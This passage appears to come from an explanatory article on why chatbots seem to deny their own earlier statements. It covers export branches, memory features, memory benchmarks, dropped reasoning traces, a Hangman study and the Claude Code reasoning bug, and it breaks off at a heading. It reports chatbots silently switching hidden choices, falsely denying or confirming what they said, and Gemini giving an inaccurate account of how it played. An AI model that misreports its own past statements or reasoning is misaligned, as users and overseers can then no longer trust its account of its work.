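An export can preserve branches that the screen hides. ChatGPT users can download their data as a ZIP file, and OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says that the conversations are in `conversations.json`, or in several numbered files if the export is large. *ChatGPT Export Format* and *Data models*, which independent developers wrote for a program that converts these files, describe their structure. The table applies the field names from these two documents to the camera conversation.

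| Field | What it holds | In the camera conversation |
|---|---|---|
| `mapping` | All the entries, listed by ID | Contains both A and B |
| `parent` | The ID of the entry before this one | The third question, for both A and B |
| `children` | The IDs of the entries that follow | A and B, in the third question's entry |
| `message` | The message itself, with its author | "You have 30 days", in A's entry |
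| `current_node` | The last entry on the active path | The newest message on B's branch |
| `default_model_slug` | A model name, "auto" or nothing | One value for the whole conversation |

The converter rebuilds a readable conversation by starting at `current_node` and following each `parent` to the root, which leaves A out. A script in the forum thread *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* does the same. The script also skips most system messages and keeps only the first part of each message, so it can omit content even from the active branch.

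`current_node` marks the active path in the exported file, which may not be the path that contains the denial. If the customer switched to A after the argument and then requested the export, a converter that follows `current_node` would show the promise and leave out the denial. Starting from the denial's entry and following its parents avoids this mistake. The model may still have received something different, because the software may have truncated or summarised the path before sending it.

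The export also includes `chat.html`, a version for reading in a browser, which can mislead people who check only that file. One user in *Urgent regression* couldn't find the missing versions there but recovered them from the JSON file. In wthrhonda211's thread, another user first reported that the export contained only the final conversation, then found the missing branches in `conversations.json`. These are individual reports about particular dates, and Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* warns that export formats can change without notice.

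### Shared links and screenshots

A shared link usually contains less. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT FAQ* describes it as a read-only copy of a conversation. If the copy includes only the branch on the screen, a link made from branch B would show the chatbot saying 14 days throughout, and a reader would conclude that the customer had misremembered. A link made from branch A would show the promise but not the later denial.

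An unaltered screenshot of "You have 30 days" can prove that the answer appeared, but not that it was on the branch that led to the denial. The customer could put genuine screenshots of that answer and "I never said 30 days" side by side and appear to have caught the chatbot contradicting its own record. A continuous screen recording that scrolls from the promise to the denial would be better evidence because it would show both on the same branch. A visible "1/2" beside the third answer would be a reason to look for another version, but ChatGPT's counters have disappeared so often that a missing one is only weak evidence that no other version exists.

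## Memory features and denials across separate chats

A chatbot's earlier statement reaches the model differently depending on whether it was made in the current chat or a previous one. With each request, the software normally resends only messages from the current chat. A new chat therefore starts without the old transcript, unless a memory feature (a product function that stores or retrieves material from earlier chats) inserts something from it into the context.

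Suppose the camera customer reads "You have 30 days to return the camera" on Monday and closes the chat. On Tuesday they open a new one and type "You told me 30 days yesterday, so can I still send it back?" If the shop's chatbot has no memory feature, the customer's message is the model's only evidence of what was said on Monday. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the reply depends on what the feature saved from Monday and whether any of it reached the model on Tuesday.

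### Stored notes

The older of the two main designs is a list of notes. In early 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to display its hidden instructions, which described a tool called "bio". When the model sent a note to this tool, the software stored the note and added it, but not the original chat, to the context of future conversations.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model wrote these notes during the conversation and needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes memories from many of a user's past chats at once. The 2026 version uses this process to keep a broader summary up to date. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that some users can switch back to the older list, so two people using ChatGPT on the same day may have different kinds of memory.

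Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, and they are available in the next conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, writes one summary of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. Gemini's list is closer to ChatGPT's original one. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* tells users to type entries in the settings or ask Gemini to remember something during a chat.

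### Searching past chats

The other design keeps the old chats and searches them when the model or the surrounding software decides a search would help. The system forms a query, finds matching passages and adds them to the context, which the model then uses to write its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

In 2025, Willison found that Claude had one tool that searched past conversations for relevant material and another that fetched recent chats by date. Claude's searches appear on screen as tool calls. Only paid plans include them, so a free user can have stored notes but no way to search past chats. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini analyses the prompt to determine whether past chats could help with the answer. ChatGPT likewise searches a user's history only when the result is likely to improve the response.

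The table shows what each company documents about its current version. All three products combine the two designs.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | A summary updated in the background, or a list of saved memories | Topics saved during chats | Entries the user types or asks Gemini to save |
| Use of past chats | When likely to improve a response | When the user refers to earlier chats, on paid plans | When past chats could help with the answer |
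| Temporary or incognito chats | Create no memories; the user chooses at the start whether the chat can use existing ones | Add nothing to memory, and later searches skip them | Save no activity to the user's account |
| After the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Related memory entries remain | The same fact may remain in a connected app, such as Gmail |

Projects, which group related chats, can also limit which earlier chats a chatbot can draw on. Claude gives each project its own memory and limits searches inside it to that project. ChatGPT offers a similar project-only setting, which stops chats inside and outside the project from referencing each other. If Monday's chat was in a project and Tuesday's wasn't, the 30 days could be stored but unavailable to Tuesday's chat.

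### How Monday's promise goes missing

The memory feature may never have saved Monday's promise. Garimella examined 12,112 ChatGPT memory entries from 766 users, about 16 each, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* and found that most were mundane preferences or work context. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers also consists mainly of facts about the user, such as their role, the people in their life and how they like to communicate. A feature like this might save "The customer owns a mirrorless camera" and nothing about returns. On Tuesday the chatbot could then recommend a suitable lens while denying that it promised 30 days for returns, and the customer might reasonably wonder why it remembers the camera but not the promise.

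A chatbot may also lack an earlier statement because its memory hasn't updated yet. If its summary updates every 24 hours, a promise made on Monday evening may be missing on Tuesday morning. Redesigning a memory feature can also lose information. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory in 2026, it told those who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory and paste it back in by September 9.

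A memory feature can also save the user's words without the chatbot's. In May 2025, a security researcher inspected what ChatGPT kept about recent chats. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reports entries for about 40 chats, each with a timestamp, a summary of a few words and every message the user had typed. One entry contained "how's the weather in seattle?" and "How about Portland", but neither of ChatGPT's answers. Willison quotes notes on the same feature by another person, who also found only the user's messages.

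If the shop's chatbot worked this way, Tuesday's context would contain the customer's question, "How long do I have to return the camera?", but not the chatbot's answer, "You have 30 days". This leaves out the statements a chatbot is likely to be accused of denying. OpenAI has redesigned the feature since then, and its help page doesn't specify whether the new summary keeps ChatGPT's own answers.

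A chatbot's stored version of an earlier chat may be out of date or differ from what the chatbot said. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the old saved memories often became stale and could contradict each other. The new system revises memories over time, for example from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

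That helps the chatbot answer where the user is now, but it can make it harder to answer what the chatbot said earlier. Suppose the shop cuts its return period to 14 days and the customer discusses this in another chat. The memory feature replaces "30 days" with "14 days", and the chatbot then says, "I told you 14 days." The note gives the current policy correctly, but the chatbot said 30 days on Monday. A system could avoid this error by keeping both figures with their dates. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes roughly this approach, with a timeline that records when someone asserted each fact and when another fact replaced it.

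Retrieval can also miss a stored promise. The software may not search at all, or it may find a different chat about returns. Popular Science's *How to get Gemini to remember (or forget) everything you’ve said* reports that Gemini's recall of past chats mostly worked well in testing, but that it sometimes missed details or, more often, picked out the wrong ones.

The memory feature may instead have been off. If the customer paused Claude's memory on Monday, turning it back on later doesn't add Monday's chat. If Monday's chat was temporary, it created no memory. Google lets users turn off personalisation for a single Gemini chat. Gemini then ignores past chats but can still use earlier messages in the current one, so it may be able to recall what it said earlier in that chat but not what it said in another chat the day before.

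These steps compound. If the promise has an 80% chance of getting into storage, an 80% chance of staying accurate once there and an 80% chance of being found on Tuesday, then the chance that it reaches the model is

$$0.8\times0.8\times0.8=0.512,$$

or about 51%. The figures are invented, but they show how a feature whose parts all work fairly well can still lose about half of such statements. Even then the model may not use what it gets, and in one published user case a system denied having memories that were in its prompt.

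Users can sometimes check which step failed. If Claude shows no search in Tuesday's chat, that suggests it never looked at Monday's, and its settings list every stored topic. ChatGPT's summary is weaker evidence, because OpenAI says it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. The sources shown under a reply may also be incomplete, and Google warns that Gemini's label for saved info is occasionally wrong. For ChatGPT's older notes, the data a user can request from OpenAI may be a better record, and it may show when ChatGPT wrote a note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used messages from the "bio" tool to find memory entries in data that 80 people had requested.

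### Remembering a statement the chatbot never made

A stored note can also cause the opposite error, in which the chatbot claims to have said something it didn't. Suppose the customer asks on Monday, "Is it 60 days?" and the chatbot answers, "No, you have 30 days." If the feature keeps only the question, or shortens the exchange to "Discussed a 60-day return period", the chatbot may say on Tuesday, "As I told you yesterday, you have 60 days." Monday's transcript doesn't support this, but it is a reasonable reading of a bad note. Compaction can cause the same error within one chat, although there the customer can scroll up to the original.

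OpenAI gives a similar example of a stale memory. A user at home in California asks for takeaway food, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore because it still has a saved memory of a trip that has ended. This mistake is about the user rather than an earlier answer, but if the user objected, ChatGPT might well reply that the user had said they were in Singapore, which would be true but no longer relevant.

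False recollections can also lead to denials. On Wednesday the shop's chatbot, now with a corrected note, might say "I never told you 60 days". It didn't say that on Monday, but it did on Tuesday. A memory entry is therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot said, particularly as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users edit stored memories. Someone has to open the original chats to find out.

Wrong notes may also be marked as more certain than they should be. The ChatGPT memory that Embrace The Red inspected listed conclusions about the user, such as where they lived, with the label "Confidence=high". If a mistaken conclusion had this label, the model would probably repeat it with little hedging.

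### Tests of memory across chats

Most tests of conversational memory measure what a system remembers about the user. OpenAI describes three for ChatGPT, covering facts about the user, the user's preferences, and questions whose answers change over time. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026), a page from a company that sells chatbots, gives OpenAI's result for factual recall as 82.8%, up from 41.5% for the 2024 version. A system could score 100% on all three tests and still have no record of its own earlier statements, such as a promise of 30 days.

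LongMemEval, a widely used memory test from 2024, has 500 questions and separates those about something the assistant said in a single chat from those about something the user said. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes two settings for the test, one with about 50 past chats (115,000 tokens) and one with about 500 (1.5 million tokens). *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts memory systems' published scores at roughly 68% to 85%. Those are overall scores, so a system near the top of the range could still be bad at recalling its own statements.

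Separate scores would also be imprecise if a type had few questions. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *Convomem Benchmark*, point out that LongMemEval has only 30 questions about preferences. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.18,$$

or 18 percentage points either way. Their own test, ConvoMem, has 75,336 questions, of which 12,745 ask about the assistant's earlier statements. By the same formula, the margin for that category would be under one point. In one example, the assistant recommends a tool called Linear and the user later asks, "What project management tool did you recommend for my team?" That is very close to asking which return period the shop's chatbot gave.

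Pakhomov and colleagues compared putting all the past chats into the context with using Mem0, a memory system that extracts and indexes facts from chats and retrieves the relevant ones. For facts about the user, accuracy started at 94.7% with the full history and 77.5% with Mem0. After 300 chats, with the answer in a single message, it had fallen to about 84% and 61%. Smaller models had already answered every question correctly when given only the relevant chats, so the failures came from finding or using the evidence rather than from unclear questions.

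The comparisons with Mem0 cover facts about the user, preferences and unstated connections, but not the assistant's own statements. Mem0 might fall further behind on those statements if its extraction favours the user's words, but the user-fact scores don't measure this. The chats were also synthetic, and the models came from the Gemini 2.5 family, which Google has since replaced. It is still plausible that newer systems also lose less information when a short history is sent in full than when parts of it are selected. Sending the full history costs more as it grows, up to 95 times as much per answer as Mem0 in these tests. It was faster than Mem0 at first, but became slower after about 10 to 20 chats.

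*DyadMem* (2026) separates the two speakers when it creates memories from a chat. Its rules allow different types of memory from the user's messages and from the assistant's, though both can produce a record of an event. "The assistant told the customer they had 30 days" would be an event record, and it shows who said it, unlike a note that reads only "Return period: 30 days".

LongMemEval and ConvoMem also test abstention, in which the right response is to say that the earlier chats don't contain the answer. This discourages invented memories like the 60 days. But a false denial would use roughly the same words as a correct abstention, such as "There is no information in prior conversations". A system that gave this reply to every question would get full marks for abstention and almost none for recall, so a developer who tuned a chatbot on abstention alone could make false denials more common.

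Scores for updated facts have a similar problem. If a meeting moves from Tuesday to Friday, ConvoMem counts only Friday as correct, which rewards a system for forgetting or ignoring the earlier day. A test in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) is closer to the customer's complaint, because the model must detect and reconcile inconsistent statements from widely separated turns. A system that did this well would identify both the 30 days and the 14 days instead of reporting one and denying the other.

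A direct question may also overstate how well a chatbot remembers in ordinary conversation. *MemUse* (2026) reports a four-month trial in which 40 people had 1,872 sessions with chatbots under seven different memory conditions. Accuracy on direct questions ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% depending on the condition, yet users' satisfaction didn't change. The researchers then collected 72 moments from real conversations when something the user said called for a memory. One system answered correctly 78.8% of the time when asked directly about the relevant facts, but referred to them in its conversational replies only 7.9% of the time.

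The question "You told me 30 days yesterday, so can I still send it back?" is more like those conversational moments than a test question, because the customer is asking about the return and mentions the promise only in passing. The model might therefore fail to use a memory that it could have produced if the customer had asked, "What return period did you give me yesterday?" Asking that second question in a fresh chat, without mentioning 30 days, would be a useful check. If the chatbot answers "30 days", the promise was probably stored all along, although the model could also have guessed a common return period.

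## Reasoning that is not carried to the next turn

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The software around them often handles this reasoning differently from the messages and may not carry it to the next turn. A model can therefore have every message on the customer's screen in its context but lack the reasoning behind its own replies. If the customer later asks about that reasoning, the model may deny that it happened.

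### What a reasoning trace contains

A reasoning trace is text that a model writes for itself before its visible answer. Because the trace comes first, it can affect every token of the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In a sample record on that page, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 tokens are reasoning, so the user would see only about 14% of what the model wrote.

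Suppose the camera customer writes on 15 May, "I bought the camera today. How long can I keep it before deciding?" In its trace, the model calculates that the 30-day return period ends on 14 June. The visible answer is "You can return it until 14 June." If the software leaves the trace out of later requests, the model still has the date but not the calculation. When the customer says "You told me 30 days", the chatbot may answer "I never said 30 days". That is true of the visible chat, even though the model used that figure to work out the date.

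If the customer asks where 14 June came from, the model has to work backwards from the messages. It may correctly infer that the date was based on a 30-day return period. But if the shop has since cut that period to 14 days, the model may explain the date as two weeks after a delivery on 31 May that never took place. The customer could easily take this for a cover story. In Lindsey's experiment with forced words, a model also sometimes made up a reason for a word it hadn't chosen.

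A model that no longer has its earlier reasoning trace can deny an intention ("I never meant that to cover opened boxes"), a reason ("Price wasn't why I recommended that lens") or having considered an option that it rejected. In each case, the information was in the trace but not in the visible answer.

A lost reasoning trace can't by itself explain why a model denies words that are still in its context. If the third visible answer was "You have 30 days to return the camera", the software can send that sentence with the fortieth request whether or not it also sends the trace. If the model receives the sentence and still denies having written it, something else must be the cause, such as overlooking the sentence or an unlucky random sample.

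Sometimes the model never wrote a reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, write one only if the developer turns the feature on, and that a model may skip it for a simple request. An answer like "You have 30 days" may need no written reasoning. If the customer asks why the chatbot gave that figure, "I didn't write down a reason" may be more accurate than a detailed explanation.

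### When the user quotes the reasoning back

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the raw text of their commercial models' reasoning, but both can provide a summary, which a chat app can show users above the answer. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.

The customer might open this summary, read "Calculating the 30-day return period from the purchase date", and paste it into the chat ten exchanges later as proof. If the software has dropped the trace, the model has no record of that reasoning except the customer's message, and may reply that it never considered 30 days. If the trace is still in the context, the model can confirm the figure but may deny having written that sentence. The denial would be correct because another model wrote the summary, but the customer sees the sentence under the chatbot's name.

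*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which these summaries revealed a change that was not visible in the chat. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and draws a blank for each letter, and the other player guesses letters. On 25 November 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to host a game. They guessed the letter A, then paused the game and asked whether the word was written anywhere the chatbot could see.

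In a game of hangman, Gemini 3's first reasoning summary gave the secret word as GALAXY, and the board showed six blanks. After the player guessed A, its second summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A, although GALAXY has two. A player who had opened the first summary could have taken a screenshot and objected, "You chose GALAXY." If the app had dropped the first reasoning trace, as the switch to JUNGLE suggests, Gemini would have had no record of that choice.

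The other two chatbots gave less evidence. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, showed no reasoning, so it may never have chosen a word. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was hidden, so there was no way to check its answer that its seven-letter word contained an A. All three then said they had no stored word, but the researchers had told them to say so if they couldn't see one.

Gemini also gave a candid-sounding explanation of how it had been playing. The explanation was right that the word had not been stored, but wrong that Gemini had checked the guess against every word that would fit the board rather than one particular word. Its summary from the previous turn showed it checking the guess against JUNGLE.

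### Why the model can't recover a lost choice

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a more capable model would have the same problem. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. If *x*ₜ is the user's message in round *t*, *y*ₜ is the reply and *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before that round, then

$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t),$$

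where π gives the probability of each possible reply. A model can reason at length before each reply and still be public-only, as long as the software discards the trace afterwards.

The proof concerns "private state interactive tasks", in which the agent first chooses a secret *s* from a set of possibilities. In every later round, it must give the reply *R*(*s*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), which the rules determine from the secret, the history *H*ₜ₋₁ and the new message *x*ₜ. In Hangman, the secret is the word, and the rules determine whether a guessed letter is in it and where.

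A good host must meet two conditions. Hidden-state consistency means that all its replies are correct for one secret that never changes. Public underdetermination means that the visible conversation fits at least one other secret until the game's rules have narrowed the possibilities to one, so the host hasn't revealed the word. The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

To see why, suppose the board shows `_ _ A N E` and only two words in the game's dictionary fit, CRANE and PLANE. The player asks, "Is there a C?" The correct answer is "yes" if the host chose CRANE and "no" if it chose PLANE. The host has only the visible conversation to work from, which is the same in both cases, so its probability of answering "yes" is the same number *q* in both. Being certain to answer correctly would require *q* = 1 for CRANE and *q* = 0 for PLANE, so the host must sometimes fail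 for at least one of the words. The general proof replaces CRANE and PLANE with any two secrets that still fit, and the question about C with any question that has a different correct answer for each secret.

If the host was equally likely to have chosen either word, the chance of a wrong answer is

$$\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12q=\tfrac12.$$

The *q* cancels out, so a host that always says "yes", one that always says "no" and one that flips a coin are each wrong half the time.

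A bias helps only if it also affected the original choice. If the host picks CRANE with probability *p*, the error rate becomes *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. With *p* = 0.9, a host that always answers "yes" is wrong 10% of the time. With *p* = 1, it is never wrong, because it can pick CRANE again on the next turn without retaining the word. The paper's definitions don't exclude such a host, so the theorem needs the added assumption that the host could have picked more than one word.

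This exception has some practical relevance because the models in the paper favoured certain words. When asked to reveal its secret word, the larger of two GPT-OSS models most often answered "planet", and the smaller one "python". A model that strongly favours one word can guess its lost choice more often than chance.

A wrong answer can also go unnoticed. If the host chose CRANE, lost the choice and answered "no", only PLANE still fits the board. Every later answer can be consistent with PLANE, so the finished game contains no contradiction. A player could detect the switch by seeing the original choice, as with GALAXY, or by asking about several words from the same point in the game.

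### An experiment with forked games

Baldelli and colleagues used the second method in their experiment. A simple program prompted the model to choose an English word privately, then guessed letters. At the fourth exchange, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate and allowed only "yes" or "no". They used five candidates that fit the board, including the word the model had revealed.

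A game counted as consistent if the model said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four. The researchers played 50 games for each combination of model, task and memory method. They set the temperature to 0.3, so the model's replies could still vary.

The study used two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which are open-weight models that anyone can download and run. In one condition, the software discarded the reasoning trace after every turn. In another, it kept all the traces and told the model it could use them.

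The second task, Diagnosis Simulator, is closer to something people might do with a chatbot. The model plays a patient with a hidden illness, and a medical student asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms. If the illness changes partway through, the student may practise on symptoms that don't all belong to one disease. The table gives the percentage of consistent games.

| Task and treatment of traces | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
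|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hangman, discarded | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Diagnosis Simulator, discarded | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis Simulator, kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |

The Hangman scores without traces are about what guessing would produce. Suppose a model has no favourite word and answers each of the five questions independently. It does best by saying "yes" one time in five, and its chance of a consistent game is then

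$$0.2\times0.8^4\approx0.08,$$

or 8%. The observed scores of 2% to 12% correspond to between one and six games out of 50.

The difference in Hangman between discarding and keeping traces is far too large to be chance, and it didn't depend on forking at turn 4. When the researchers reran the test on GPT-OSS 120B with forks at turns 2, 4, 6 and 8, consistency was 8% to 18% without traces and 94% to 100% with them. The main experiment gave only 82% for the same model with traces kept, so the individual percentages are less precise than they look.

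Keeping the traces worked less well in Diagnosis Simulator, and with Qwen3 32B it raised consistency only from 12% to 16%. The researchers report that this model strongly tended to name the illness in the visible conversation before anyone asked it to. They counted every such game as a failure, regardless of what remained in the model's context, which probably explains much of the low score.

GPT-OSS 120B scored only 54% on the same task with its traces kept. It scored 96% when a separate step after each reply wrote the important facts into a short private note, which the software added to the next request. The notes were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the traces. Perhaps the model found the illness more easily in a short note than in pages of old reasoning. But Qwen3 235B did better with full traces (82%) than with notes (56%).

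Ordinary memory systems were mostly no substitute for carrying the reasoning forward. None of the four tested, including Mem0, was consistent in more than 14% of Hangman games. In one game, Mem0 had stored the player's guesses and the number of lives but not the secret word. These systems save the messages between people and chatbots, and the word never appeared in those messages. The evidence is less clear in Diagnosis Simulator, where Mem0 with GPT-OSS 120B reached 50%, close to the 54% with full reasoning traces.

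### How the models failed

The researchers sorted the failures into four types. Suppose that the model reveals PLANE in one branch.

- All denial: it says "no" to every candidate, including PLANE.
- State substitution: it says "no" to PLANE but "yes" to another word, such as CRANE.
- Over-confirmation: it says "yes" to PLANE and also to CRANE.
- Leakage: it wrote PLANE in the visible conversation before the reveal.

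All denial is the failure most like a chatbot saying "I never said that". It was the usual failure for GPT-OSS 20B, especially in Diagnosis Simulator. GPT-OSS 120B also tended to deny every illness in that task, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words, even though it was missing the same kind of information. A chatbot that has lost its reasoning may therefore falsely agree with a customer instead of denying what it said, and the customer would have much less reason to complain.

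The experiment is good evidence that losing a trace makes a model inconsistent about a secret choice. It is much weaker evidence about denials of earlier statements, because the model revealed its word only in a parallel branch. The branch in which it said "no" to PLANE contained no message in which it had said PLANE. The model was contradicting its answer from another branch, much as a chatbot may contradict an answer that the user has regenerated.

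The format also ruled out the most accurate reply. A model that had lost its word could answer only "yes" or "no", not "I no longer have the word I chose". Some of the models might have said this if they could have answered freely, although the three commercial chatbots all kept playing until the researchers challenged them.

The researchers also removed the traces deliberately, so the scores don't measure how often a commercial chatbot loses its reasoning. The removal was realistic for the GPT-OSS models, though, because OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer.

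### A fault that cleared reasoning in Claude Code

In spring 2026, a fault removed reasoning from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which was in everyday use. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes the fault.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for each change to the user's program remain available to the model on later turns. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The update was supposed to clear older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block.

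If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic says the bug made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", and users reported both problems along with odd choices of tools.

Suppose a programmer asks for a faster search function before lunch, and Claude decides in its reasoning to keep an old function because another file uses it. After lunch, the programmer asks, "Why did you keep the old one?" Claude can see that the function is still there, but it can no longer see its reason for keeping it. It might say that it overlooked the function, or delete it and then discover that the other file uses it. If Claude had given its reason in a visible message, the bug wouldn't have removed that message.

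In the puzzle-game test, the model could see its past moves but not its past reasoning, and OpenAI found that the model had to work out the game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, the model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

The Claude Code fault is useful evidence because Anthropic could identify the exact change that caused it, and the symptoms fit what the change removed. But Claude Code also used a lower default level of reasoning from 4 March until Anthropic reversed that change on 7 April. For almost two weeks, some users had both problems at once, which makes their effects harder to separate. An instruction to write shorter replies caused further trouble from 16 to 20 April. The postmortem doesn't report how many sessions lost their reasoning or how often Claude denied an earlier decision.

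Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. For 15 days, a user who suspected that Claude had lost its reasoning could have been right even though the company's tests showed nothing wrong.

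### What current models keep

Many models no longer discard their reasoning between turns by default, although it was once reasonable to say that chatbots did. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that the service automatically removed reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models still described the same practice when GPT-5.5 was current. Baldelli and colleagues relied on documentation from that period.

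OpenAI's *Model guidance* states that GPT-5.6 uses the available reasoning from all turns by default, whereas earlier OpenAI models use only reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic's Claude models keep earlier reasoning from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Google's *Thought Signatures* says that Gemini models from 3.5 Flash onwards use reasoning from all previous turns if the developer sends it back. Gemini 3, which switched from GALAXY to JUNGLE, predates that change.

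| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Kept from all turns |
| Earlier OpenAI models | Not used after the current turn |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos | Kept |
| Older Claude Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku up to 4.5 | Removed once the user sends a new message |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and later | Used if the developer sends it back |
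| GPT-OSS | To be removed after the final answer |

GPT-6 also supports persisted reasoning, OpenAI's name for reasoning carried across turns, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. That doesn't necessarily mean it is on by default. With GPT-5.6, a developer can check the `reasoning.context` field in each response to see which setting is in use.

Open-weight models are harder to generalize about because whoever runs the model also controls the software that builds the context. Two companies running the same model may therefore handle its reasoning differently. OpenAI's advice for GPT-OSS doesn't establish what happens with Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, which requires checking the chat template and the program that fills it.

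If the shop's chatbot runs on an older Claude model and looks up the returns page before answering, it keeps its reasoning while it waits for the page and writes the reply. Anthropic removes that reasoning when the customer sends the next message. The chatbot could therefore reason consistently through a long search and then, one message later, be unable to say why it chose one page over another.

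Even a model that can use its reasoning from earlier turns may not receive it. The companies return the reasoning to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer's software has to send it back or, with OpenAI's service, refer to the stored response that contains it. Suppose the camera shop uses Gemini and its software saves only the visible text of each answer. Google warns that performance may suffer if the reasoning is omitted from an ordinary text reply, but the service returns no error. The shop could run the model for months without noticing that it never received its earlier reasoning.

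Developers may also clear old reasoning to save tokens, and compaction or a change of model can remove it too. Apps are sometimes more predictable than software a shop has built for itself. OpenAI said in July 2026 that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant, both retain reasoning. Lost reasoning is therefore a less likely explanation for an apparent denial in a recent ChatGPT conversation than it would have been a year earlier, unless the conversation was long enough to be compacted.

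Changing an earlier part of the conversation can have the same effect on some newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning have changed. If they have, it rejects the request with an error. A developer can instead have the service drop the affected reasoning, and the response can then list what it dropped.

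The camera shop might trigger this by rewriting its system prompt when the return period falls from 30 days to 14. If the shop had chosen to drop the reasoning, the model would receive the new policy and its old answer, "You can return it until 14 June", without the calculation behind that date. The customer would see no sign of this, but the shop could find it in its logs if its software had saved the list of dropped blocks.

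## Repeated runs and random sampling

Because of random sampling, two customers of the camera shop with identical chats may get different answers, one "30 days" and the other "14 days". This can happen even when no messages are missing and the shop's instructions have not changed.

### From scores to words

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

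$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, while a high temperature narrows them and makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through an example of a customer-service system handling a refund dispute. The system has four possible next steps, which they treat as single tokens for simplicity.

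| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column, but the chance of denying the request rises from about 0.1% to nearly 8%.

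Some systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Suppose the software keeps only the most likely steps, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 90%. At *T* = 1, the first three steps reach 98%, so the system would never deny the request. A reply that appears in 2% of runs under one setting may therefore never appear under another, and the shop's customer normally can't see which settings the system uses.

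### How one early token commits the rest

Each token becomes part of the context for the next one. Suppose the shop's instructions now give a 14-day period, and the customer writes, "You told me 30 days, so can I still send it back?" The answer might begin with "No" only because 14 days have passed. But the rest of the sentence has to fit both that "No" and the customer's message, and "I never said 30 days" is one continuation that fits, though it would be strange after "Yes".

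Suppose the answer begins with "No" in 5% of runs, and a denial follows in 90% of those runs but only 1% of the others. The overall chance of a denial is

$$0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.01=0.0545,$$

or about 5%. These figures are invented, but with them, more than four-fifths of the denials come from runs that happened to start with "No".

A reasoning trace could help, because the model may find the third answer in the context before it starts its visible reply. But the trace is also sampled, and if it happens to start with "The customer seems to be mistaken", the visible reply will probably follow from that.

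### When two runs disagree

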